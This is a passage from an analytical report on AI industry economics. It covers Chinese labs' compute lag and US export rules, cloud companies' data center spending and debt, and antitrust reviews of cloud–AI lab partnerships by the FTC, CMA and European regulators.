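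A company in an arms race would also have kept building after a rival's success, so these plans don't show which of the two motives was behind them. But they show that American companies did not treat DeepSeek's methods as a substitute for compute. A lab with more chips can use the same methods to train a larger model. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

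### The Chinese labs' lag and their chips abroad

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The gap on some tests then narrowed. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked Kimi K3, from the Beijing lab Moonshot, third in the world and within three points of the leader. In October, a later Kimi model beat Gemini 4 Carbon on a test of office work. But by late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

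A lag of seven to ten months is about what a shortage of compute would produce. At the rates given earlier, fivefold a year for compute and threefold for methods, a Chinese lab with the same methods as the leader but a tenth of its training compute would be about ten months behind. If methods instead improved tenfold a year, the lag would be seven months. The match may be a coincidence, because Chinese labs also learn from American models through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers.

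Some of the Chinese labs' compute is outside China. US export controls long restricted shipping advanced chips to China but not renting them to Chinese companies elsewhere. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Malaysian data center. Moonshot reportedly wanted more of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for Kimi K4, a model much larger than K3 (Chen, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*). In early November it was reportedly looking for capacity at smaller European cloud companies (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). Moonshot has a partial cloud partner in China in Alibaba, which took a large stake in it in 2024 and reportedly paid partly in cloud credits, but Alibaba faces the same export controls.

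The United States closed much of this route on November 19, 2026, with a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that supplies more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. Data centers that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or face limits on future chips. The rule also requires licenses for most exports of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

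The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s in one data center or a group of linked data centers. DeepSeek used 2.7 times that much computing power to train V3. A lab that stayed under the limit could repeat that training run in about five months instead of two, but a model with several trillion weights would take far too long. Several small, unlinked sites could still be useful for experiments or serving customers.

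### Moonshot's forecast

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is among the most direct evidence that rented compute sets a lab's pace, because it links a specific delay at one company to the loss of one resource. The forecast is plausible, since a training run takes twice as long if a lab loses half of its chips and changes nothing else.

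The sources are anonymous, however, and they describe an expectation. Moonshot could want to exaggerate the harm to win help from Beijing. But *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company has been considering a Hong Kong stock market listing that could raise $5 billion, and a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to hide bad news. A longer interval between models also need not slow progress by the same proportion, since each new model could improve by more.

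Other factors also affect the pace of Chinese labs. Z.AI, another Chinese lab, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. One source told The Business Times that American labs' better defenses against distillation had contributed to the delay, and that the chip rule could now push the release into 2027. If Moonshot slows down next year, those defenses may be part of the reason. Z.AI has also released a model with 750 billion weights that it says performs like one with two to three trillion, so better methods may make up for part of the lost compute.

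Larger companies have reported similar trouble. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). An earlier delay at DeepSeek supports the same explanation. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on chips from China's Huawei, failed, and returned to Nvidia's.

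Moonshot's position is nearly the opposite of Meta's in 2025. It has competitive methods and can raise billions of dollars, but it expects to slow down because it may not be able to rent enough chips. Money therefore speeds up a lab only if a supplier is allowed and willing to sell it compute. Kimi K4's release date will soon test the expected slowdown. The model would appear around January 2027 on Moonshot's usual schedule, but in July or later without overseas chips.

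Even if Moonshot is right, the field as a whole would slow less than Moonshot, because the chips will not stay idle. The Business Times reported that Asian data centers were already approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The hourly rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7 percent, to $7.19, between the end of October and late November, though falling AI shares may also have reduced demand.

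## The contest in data center spending, 2023 to 2026

Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet together spent about $126 billion on long-lived assets in 2023. They plan to spend about $590 billion in 2026, mostly on data centers for AI. The table's figures are in billions of dollars. Those for completed years come from company filings, and the 2026 forecasts come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

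| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026, early in the year | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | About 130 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | Over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |

In the third quarter of 2026, these three companies and Meta spent $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon and Alphabet have both said they will spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach a trillion dollars that year. According to Quartz's *The AI arms race is set to top $650 billion this year*, spending in the telecom boom of the 1990s peaked at about $200 billion a year, adjusted for inflation, across dozens of companies.

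The three companies' totals are not quite comparable because Amazon's includes warehouses, robots and satellites. In the third quarter, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending. The AWS figure was almost exactly the same as Alphabet's total. Higher prices for chips and other components also account for part of the growth, so the companies' computing power has grown more slowly than their spending.

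Microsoft's forecast changed in July partly because of accounting. A lease that covers most of a building's useful life counts as capital spending, and a shorter one does not. Microsoft (2026) told investors that it now expected its data centers to last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease therefore covers only 60 percent of a building's expected life instead of all of it, and no longer counts as capital spending. Microsoft said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

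### The fear of building too little

In July 2024 an analyst asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, when the spending would pay off. He replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting", and added that Alphabet could use spare infrastructure for other purposes. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said the same month that he would rather build capacity too early than too late. By February 2026 this view was also common among investment analysts. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune that the companies' only worry was doing too little, because somebody would buy any capacity they could not use.

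A company that ignored its rivals' plans could reason the same way, so these remarks do not by themselves show an arms race. Suppose a company loses $3 of profit for each unit of capacity it lacks when customers want it, and $1 for each unit that stands idle. It should keep adding capacity until the chance that the next unit will stand idle reaches 75 percent, because a 25 percent chance of gaining $3 then balances a 75 percent chance of losing $1. The company would expect to have some idle capacity three times out of four, even though it had chosen the amount that maximizes its expected profit.

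Competitors affect how much a company loses for each unit it is short. If customers who can't get chips move to a competitor and never return, the loss might be $9 a unit, and the company should build until the chance of some capacity sitting idle reaches 90 percent. If every cloud company is short of chips, the loss is smaller because customers have nowhere else to go. Pichai's statement is consistent with either situation, since he did not say how much of the risk came from competitors.

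### What the timing of announcements can show

The companies tend to raise their forecasts within days of each other because they report their quarterly results at about the same time. In February 2026, Alphabet announced a plan to spend up to $185 billion, and Amazon announced $200 billion the next day. Thill called the contest "a game of leapfrog", but Amazon could not have planned a year of construction overnight. It might have adjusted the figure it gave the public after hearing Alphabet's, but that would be little evidence of a change in its data center plans.

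Companies' spending forecasts are also unreliable. Microsoft predicted that it would spend about $30 billion in the quarter that ended in September 2025 but spent $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025). A year later, it forecast more than $50 billion but spent $45.2 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026).

A company that orders first cannot be copying one that orders later. The later company may be copying the first, but timing alone can't prove it, since both may be responding to the same customers.

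Spending in 2023 is some evidence against an immediate reaction. Alphabet hurried to launch Bard that year, but its capital spending rose only from $31.5 billion to $32.3 billion. Amazon's fell from about $64 billion to $53 billion, mainly because it was building fewer warehouses. A shortage of Nvidia's chips may have limited spending. Alphabet was also cutting back on offices, so its AI spending must have grown faster than the total. Still, ChatGPT changed Google's release dates within weeks, while its effect on Alphabet's annual spending became obvious only in 2024. By then customers had begun to order AI services in large amounts, and their influence is hard to separate from that of Microsoft's lead.

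### Microsoft's retreat in early 2025

In early 2025 Microsoft scaled back some of its data center plans for its own reasons, which provided a rough test of whether its rivals were reacting to it. In February analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, reported that Microsoft had canceled leases on a couple of hundred megawatts of data center capacity in the United States. In March they reported that over six months it had abandoned about two gigawatts of projects in the United States and Europe. They attributed this mainly to its decision not to supply computing capacity for some of OpenAI's training. Microsoft replied that it might "strategically pace" construction in some areas but would keep growing everywhere. In April it confirmed that it was slowing or pausing some early projects, including a $1 billion project in Ohio.

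The other companies did not ease off when Microsoft did, which suggests they had not been building mainly because Microsoft was. TD Cowen reported that Google took over some of the capacity Microsoft had abandoned abroad and that Meta took some in the United States. Alphabet and Amazon kept to their plans for the year and later raised them. Oracle signed the large contracts with OpenAI that Microsoft had been unwilling to match.

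Google and Oracle behaved as companies do in a growing market. Meta is harder to classify because it had few cloud customers to win. It may have needed the data center space, or seen a chance to gain on a rival.

The case is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Microsoft's quarterly spending fell only from $22.6 billion to $21.4 billion before rising again, so rivals had little cutback to respond to. They also knew that OpenAI would buy the compute from another company. A race among the labs could have kept total spending growing even if the cloud companies did not react to each other.

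Microsoft kept turning down some business after its spending recovered. In October 2025, Satya Nadella told analysts that Microsoft had to keep money for its own research, and that each time it said no to a deal, "the day after, I feel better", as CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reported. But Microsoft had also underestimated demand, and it was soon renting capacity from smaller cloud companies to fill the gap. Competitors probably learned from this that cutting back was risky. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, attributed the third-quarter shortfall to late deliveries from those suppliers, so the $5 billion reduction in its 2026 forecast this October was not a sign of restraint.

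### Orders and shortages

Demand is the most straightforward explanation for the spending. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said in October 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Azure's revenue rose 48 percent that quarter. Google's cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). In July, Hood had told investors that whenever Microsoft's engineers got more capacity from existing machines, customers bought it within the same quarter. Executives have an incentive to claim that demand is strong, but the rise in GPU rents during the spring supports their claim. Rents should have fallen if the companies had been building far more than customers wanted.

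Customers have also signed contracts for years ahead. A company's backlog is the value of contracted services it has not yet delivered. Microsoft's commercial backlog grew from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion three months later, when it added OpenAI's new commitment to Azure. It has grown slowly since then, and was $678 billion in June 2026 and $677 billion in September, according to Ewan Scott's *Microsoft's (NASDAQ: MSFT) $677 Billion Backlog Signals AI Ambition* (2026). Google's cloud backlog had passed $500 billion by July, according to 东方财富网's *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价* (2026).

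A large part of these orders comes from two customers. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of its backlog. In July it said that the backlog had grown 84 percent in a year, but only 25 percent without OpenAI. The two growth rates are enough to calculate a minimum for OpenAI's share:

| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Backlog in June 2026 | 678 |
| Backlog in June 2025 (678 ÷ 1.84) | 368 |
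| Most that customers other than OpenAI can have had on order in June 2026 (368 × 1.25) | 461 |
| Least that OpenAI can have had on order | 217 |

OpenAI therefore made up at least 32 percent of the backlog, and more if it already had large orders in June 2025. Anthropic's $30 billion contract from November 2025 adds a few percentage points. At Google, Anthropic's minimum commitment of $121 billion equals up to 24 percent of the July backlog. Amazon's contracts with the two labs total up to $248 billion, counting OpenAI's in full and Anthropic's at its minimum.

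The labs account for much less of cloud companies' current revenue. Nearly 90 percent of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June came from customers that do not build frontier models. Ordinary businesses therefore pay for most of today's capacity, but a substantial part of the capacity under construction depends on whether two unprofitable or barely profitable companies can keep growing.

Microsoft plans to spend 44 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, well above the 25 percent growth in its backlog of orders from customers other than OpenAI. The comparison is rough, because many customers pay for computing as they use it and never appear in the backlog. But it suggests that demand from ordinary businesses explains part of the growth in Microsoft's spending and that OpenAI's orders explain much of the rest.

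A lab may order more compute because it has customers to serve or because it fears another lab will train a better model. The cloud company sees the same order either way. Rivalry among the labs can therefore drive construction that looks like a response to customer demand, even if no cloud company pays attention to its own competitors.

### Building to keep others out

A company can also build early to discourage newcomers, a strategy economists have studied since Michael Spence described it in 1977. Suppose a new cloud company could build a data center for $10 billion and would earn $13 billion from it when capacity is scarce. If an established company already has spare capacity, it can cut its prices and still cover the cost of electricity and staff, since it has already paid for the buildings and chips. The newcomer would then earn only $8 billion, so it stays away. The strategy works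 only if the spare capacity exists before the newcomer decides whether to build.

Cloud companies have had little spare capacity with which to deter competitors, and many newcomers have entered the market. Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX all expanded quickly. Microsoft signed long contracts to buy computing from some smaller cloud companies, which helped those companies borrow. It would be unlikely to do this if it wanted to keep them out.

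A milder version is more plausible. Large companies can reserve chips, power and land years ahead, leaving less for others. By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases and had another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that these commitments stretch past 2031. Orders this large hurt newcomers whether or not Alphabet intends them to, and a company expecting years of shortage would place them even without that intent. Only internal documents could show whether Alphabet ordered more than it expected to use.

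### Debt and circular financing

Until 2025 the cloud companies could pay for nearly all of this spending out of their own profits, but most no longer can. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Over 12 months, these three and Microsoft had a combined free cash flow of $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year before. Alphabet's negative $9.1 billion also reflects a European fine and the cost of TPUs it was preparing to sell. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive until at least June 2027.

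The companies have borrowed to make up the difference. The Bank of England expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

Some of the debt does not appear on the technology companies' own balance sheets. Meta, for example, owns 20 percent of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will together cost about $41 billion. It will put in about $8 billion, while outside investors and lenders supply the other $33 billion through separate companies. Meta still bears much of the risk. It will rent the finished buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029, and in the Louisiana deal it promised to compensate the investors if it leaves early and the site has lost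 too much of its value.

The Bank of England counts just over $4 trillion in such promises and ordinary debt for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. Most of this is payment for equipment and buildings that the companies expect to use, and Faisal (2026) stresses in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that the total is not a loss. Alphabet's commitments would make up about a quarter of it.

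The companies also depend on each other as customers, suppliers and shareholders. Suppose OpenAI orders $10 billion of computing from Microsoft. Microsoft rents $7 billion worth of that capacity from CoreWeave, which orders $4 billion of chips from Nvidia. The three suppliers report orders of $21 billion between them, but only OpenAI's $10 billion comes from outside the chain. If OpenAI can't pay, all three are in trouble. Adding up the industry's backlogs therefore exaggerates demand, and spreading orders over several suppliers gives less protection than it seems to.

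Investments also connect technology companies to the labs. Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in Anthropic in the June quarter. If Anthropic's prospects worsened, Microsoft would lose part of that gain just as it began to worry about Anthropic's orders. SpaceX borrowed $32 billion in November to pay for chips, although Anthropic can end its contracts with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from early next year. Nvidia has guaranteed the obligations of some companies that buy its chips, so it could have to cover their unpaid bills when its own sales were falling.

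### The Bank of England's warning and the fall in share prices

The Bank of England first expressed concern about this borrowing in December 2025, when its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) noted that debt was becoming more important to AI companies and that American share prices were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. A year later, the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and judged that trouble in one market was now more likely to spread to others. The Bank identified lower expectations of AI revenue as one thing that could strain the financing, but it did not predict a crash.

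Investors had already become less patient. Alphabet's shares fell more than 3 percent after it raised its spending plan in July. They fell more than 12 percent after its October results, a loss of over $500 billion in market value, according to ServerNews' *Alphabet не оправдала ожиданий инвесторов по выручке и прибыли* (2026). Alphabet's total revenue and operating profit were lower than analysts expected, although its cloud business grew. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on November 5, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the fall to doubts about financing and returns, and to fears that the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction. The companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion in one week later that month. Prices recovered somewhat, then fell again on December 4.

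A lower share price does not take cash away from Alphabet or Amazon, and their customers still pay their bills. After the October results, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said, "We can fund this plan." Companies that depend on borrowing have less choice. Investors recently valued some CoreWeave bonds at 74 cents on the dollar, a price at which a buyer would earn about 18 percent a year if CoreWeave repaid them in full. A business that rents out chips would find it close to impossible to take on new debt at that rate. Citigroup and JPMorgan have reportedly tried to pass on some of their AI loans to other investors.

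Lenders' caution could therefore slow construction first at the smaller cloud companies, then at the large ones that rent from them. It could also concentrate the industry further, since the richest companies could buy abandoned sites cheaply. If so, tighter lending would keep out newcomers more effectively than any deliberate strategy has.

The large companies can slow down too, though not all at once. Hood told investors in July that about two-thirds of Microsoft's spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, which it could order later "if the demand environment changes". Nadella added that everyone in the industry was reading a book called *1873*, named after the year a railroad boom ended in a financial panic. Alphabet's long purchase commitments probably give it less freedom. About 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on networking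 equipment and servers, and it expects the servers to last six years. If demand is lower than expected, Alphabet will have only a few years to earn back that money, whereas railroad companies could wait decades for traffic.

By the end of October, none of the three companies had cut its plans in response to the market, but most of the share price falls came later. Their full forecasts for 2027, due early next year, will be the first to take those falls into account.

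### How far the spending looks like an arms race

The cloud companies' spending looks more like a response to a growing market than an arms race. They have sold nearly all the capacity they can build, and when Microsoft held back, others took over its sites. Rivalry still raises the amount each company thinks it is safe to build, because customers can leave. That effect can't be measured from the public record.

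The case for an arms race is stronger among the labs that buy compute from the cloud companies, but it has limits there too. OpenAI accounted for between a third and a half of Microsoft's backlog in the first half of 2026. About half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users in 2025. If OpenAI divides the compute it has ordered the same way, and does all of its research only because other labs do, rivalry among labs would account for roughly a sixth to a quarter of Microsoft's backlog. That is a large share, but well below the half needed to make the build-up mainly a race. The figure could be higher if OpenAI also serves many users at a loss to keep them from its rivals.

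Meta fits the description best because it has no large cloud business whose orders could justify its data centers. It told investors in October that its Muse models were very expensive to run and would become profitable only after it made them more than ten times as efficient. Zuckerberg's stated fear of being late is consistent with an arms race or a patent race, but also with a simple belief that AI will be very profitable.

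A rise in interest rates could provide better evidence of how much rivalry drives spending than anything so far. In Richardson's model, a 10 percent increase in every company's burden would halve their spending if k were 0.9, but reduce it by only 9 percent if they ignored each other. If the companies cut back sharply in 2027 while their orders held up, rivalry probably drove more of the earlier growth than it now appears. If they kept building while orders fell, that would be the clearest sign yet of an arms race.

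## What competition authorities found in the partnerships

Competition authorities can demand contracts and internal memos that outsiders rarely see. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over theirs, using a power that lets it study an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose. The orders covered the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. FTC staff asked for the agreements, the reasons for each deal and any analysis of its effect on competition. They also asked for senior managers' documents dated from January 2022 onward on exclusivity and on each company's willingness to supply others. The companies sent material until September 2024, and staff published their report in January 2025.

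The agency had not reviewed these deals as mergers. American companies must report many large acquisitions before completing them, but the lawyers Weber and Levesque explain in *Cloud service-AI partnerships* that this rule did not apply to these deals. Microsoft's investment did not give it control of OpenAI as the filing law defines control, and OpenAI was exempt as a nonprofit. Google and Amazon lent Anthropic money through convertible notes, which need no filing until they convert into shares. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, accused the cloud companies of designing the deals to avoid review. But startups often raise money through convertible notes, so their use does not prove that motive.

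### The terms of the three deals

Press reports and company announcements had already revealed most of the sums:

| Partnership | Investment reported by January 2025 | Cloud spending the lab had promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | Billions of dollars; exact sum not public |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise made with the second $4 billion |
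| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested in it. FTC staff suggested that a lab might also agree to a longer spending commitment than it otherwise would, because the same negotiation brought it investment and scarce chips.

Discounts let the money buy more computing. At half the list price, for example, $4 billion buys computing that would otherwise cost $8 billion. FTC staff did not publish the partners' rates. For comparison, Google publicly offered about 56 percent off some GPU rentals to customers who committed for three years, and according to one industry guide, 6 percent was reasonable for a customer who promised to spend $1 million a year with Amazon.

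One cloud company described the parity it had sought between its own service and other places where customers could buy the lab's models: the same models and updates at the same time, the same features, the same prices, equal pay for salespeople and equal marketing. Equal prices can discourage a lab from cutting prices, because if it offers a 20 percent cut to attract new users to the lab's own service, it must give the same cut to everyone who already buys through its partner.

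The partnerships also gave cloud companies confidential information. At least one could see how many customers used its partner lab's own service and how the lab's revenue changed from week to week. One document called a partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. This information can help a cloud company build suitable data centers early, but it also reveals the lab's plans to a competitor.

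In at least one partnership, engineers could move to the other company and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for sharing technical knowledge. Labs also held regular meetings with their partners' engineers to fix faults that were blocking their work.

FTC staff described long migrations as one of the difficulties of switching suppliers. OpenAI agreed to move to Azure in July 2019 and still seemed to be moving in December 2020, 17 months later. The evidence that the move was still under way is thin, since it comes from a note on a change to GPT-2's public code, and GPT-2 was by then an old model. Labs can also face fees for moving their data out of a cloud.

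### What the internal documents show about pace

At least one company believed that only a few developers could build models much beyond the best available in 2024, and that partnerships were an important way for labs to get enough compute to stay ahead. A cloud company wrote that the quality of AI systems was "mostly constrained" by the compute available to train them. According to another document, progress at the largest scale depended mainly on money and compute, but also strongly on talent.

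These statements are good evidence that the companies expected the partnerships to speed up the labs, but weaker evidence that the partnerships did so. A cloud company has a reason to believe that progress depends on what it sells, and people who want approval for a multibillion-dollar deal will stress its importance.

Other documents suggest that partnerships affected how fast the cloud companies developed their own models. At least one company had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them, which it thought could "accelerate our development efforts". Another company worried that it would miss the chance to develop technology for AI applications if it waited for its own models to mature. With a partner, it could learn sooner how to refine such models.

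Executives at one cloud company agreed that paying twice for model development made no sense, and they considered cutting the company's own research. FTC staff did not name the company or say whether it made the cuts. All three cloud companies were still developing their own models when the report came out.

In a 2023 document, one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed GPUs for short periods but could not sign long contracts. According to an internal document, a few large customers with steep discounts were also using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, which encouraged hoarding. If these customers left chips idle, progress across the field slowed, but if they used them for bigger training runs, frontier models may have improved sooner while smaller developers waited. The published extracts do not report how much the chips were used, which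 would help distinguish the two cases.

### The limits of the FTC study

FTC staff wrote that the report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They had documents from only five companies and did not demand any from rival labs, smaller cloud companies or customers. To protect trade secrets, they removed most names and many figures. A term found in "at least one" partnership may therefore be in one or all three, and readers cannot link most of the internal remarks to later events.

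All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but the two Republicans objected to its fifth section, on possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that a study of three deals, finished within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry or even about the deals themselves. He advised readers to skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He also thought AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the large technology companies' dominance, so the FTC should neither rush to regulate it nor let those companies control the challengers.

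Holyoak (2025) joined that dissent in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She accepted that the documents clearly showed the cloud companies' significant role in shaping AI. For later work, she mainly suggested examining whether contracts between AI companies could restrict free speech in consumer products. Both commissioners objected to predictions drawn from the contract terms that staff had found, but neither disputed the terms themselves. Staff had excluded the effect on competition from the study.

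### What "material influence" means in Britain

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships under merger law. It can review a deal that gives one company material influence over another, even if the investor owns few shares. Material influence is the ability to meaningfully affect a company's strategy and market behavior. The next level is de facto control, which is the ability to determine that strategy, and the highest is legal control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) explains that a move from one level to a higher one can also count as a merger.

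A company usually gains influence over another through votes and board seats, but a supplier can also influence a customer that depends on it. Suppose a lab gets nearly all its chips from one cloud company and could not replace them for a year. If the lab drops a plan to sell through a rival cloud because it fears losing those chips, the supplier has influenced its strategy.

Influence alone does not give the CMA jurisdiction over a partnership. When it reviewed the Anthropic deals in 2024, jurisdiction also required that Anthropic have UK sales of more than £70 million, or that the two companies together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that neither condition was met and did not decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic.

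In *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes or board seat, and its agreements to supply compute and sell Claude were not exclusive. It could consult Anthropic's management on important business questions, but other investors had the same or similar rights. Anthropic's UK sales were also below £70 million.

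Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had not investigated then because AI was at an early stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. By the time the partnership mattered commercially, the CMA had missed the deadline, which is normally four months from a merger's completion or from the date when the important facts become known. It could then treat the partnership as a merger only if it found that Microsoft had since gained control.

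That became a serious possibility in November 2023, when Microsoft offered jobs to Sam Altman and OpenAI's staff after the board fired him. Microsoft had received less than an hour's notice of the firing. The CMA concluded that Microsoft's support may have been necessary for Altman's return, but that OpenAI's executives and employees had also put heavy pressure on the board.

OpenAI's account of Microsoft's power changed during the investigation. It first said that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but in September 2024 it described several ways in which Microsoft could put pressure on it. By then OpenAI wanted better terms from Microsoft, which is a reason to treat the later account with caution, but internal documents supported part of it. Microsoft's hold over compute had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds.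 In 2023 OpenAI also asked Microsoft about a collaboration with a software company that competed with it, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but did not control it. OpenAI's freedom to seek new compute elsewhere, gained that January, contributed to the decision. The decision meant only that the CMA could not review the partnership as a merger, and the CMA stressed that it had not found the partnership harmless.

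Critics saw political pressure in the outcome. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* quotes the campaign group Foxglove's charge that technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. It also notes that the decision came one day after the formal inquiry began, but the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that officials had first asked for comments 15 months earlier, in December 2023. The officials wrote that no clear line separates influence from control, so the decision required judgment. Outsiders can't fully check that judgment because the CMA removed much of the evidence from the public version.

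### Germany, the European Union and later American cases

German law had a similar gap. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that OpenAI had no substantial business in Germany until 2023, several years after Microsoft first invested. It then decided that the companies' ties had not deepened enough since then to count as a new merger.

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the employees of Inflection, a smaller lab, without buying the company. The Bundeskartellamt's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) explains that such a hiring, together with agreements on financing and the use of technology, can count as a merger. The authority could not review this one, however, because Inflection had too little business in Germany.

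The German government has proposed that merger reviews also consider the business a company is expected to do in Germany. Mondaq's *German merger control amendments* reports that the government cited the Microsoft–OpenAI case as a reason. This would let officials act while a lab is still small, but they would have to predict which small labs will matter, and investors would face more uncertainty.

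Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, can also prohibit certain anticompetitive practices by Microsoft even when there is no merger. It has this power because it placed the company under rules for firms that are important across many markets (*Microsoft also subject to extended abuse control pursuant to Section 19a GWB*, 2024).

The European Commission began examining Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in January 2024. That June Margrethe Vestager, then the competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger law did not apply, though officials would keep looking at the exclusivity terms. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should face the EU's rules for "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers, and aimed to finish in about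 a year. The investigations concern cloud customers in general, so a decision against the companies would not by itself change their contracts with AI labs.

The US Justice Department went further than any of these reviews. After winning its case against Google's search monopoly, it proposed in November 2024 that Google be required to sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the demand in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences in AI, so Google kept its stake in Anthropic. The department asked instead for notice of Google's future AI investments.

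### How partnerships could shut out rivals

Economists call it foreclosure when a company keeps rivals from getting supplies or reaching customers. A cloud company could foreclose rival labs by refusing to rent them chips. An exclusive contract could foreclose rival cloud companies by depriving them of a large customer or of models their own customers want. The CMA was especially concerned that Microsoft might restrict other companies' access to OpenAI's models, because Microsoft already had strong positions in cloud computing and office software.

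A supplier loses profit when it refuses to sell, so it must also have a reason to refuse. Suppose a cloud company owns 15 percent of lab A and could make a $2 billion profit by renting chips to lab B. If it refuses, lab B loses customers, and lab A earns $3 billion more. The cloud company's share of that is $450 million, which is less than the $2 billion it gave up.

| What happens to the chips after a refusal | Profit lost by refusing lab B | Gain through the stake in lab A | Net result |
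|---|---|---|---|
| They stand idle | $2 billion | $0.45 billion | Loses $1.55 billion |
| Another customer takes them, for a profit of $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.45 billion | Gains $0.25 billion |

If the cloud company has idle chips, it would need to own more than two-thirds of lab A to profit from refusing to supply lab A's rival. In a shortage, a small stake is enough, because the company can easily find another buyer for the chips. The incentive to foreclose rivals is therefore strongest when chips are scarce, as they were in 2023 and again in 2026.

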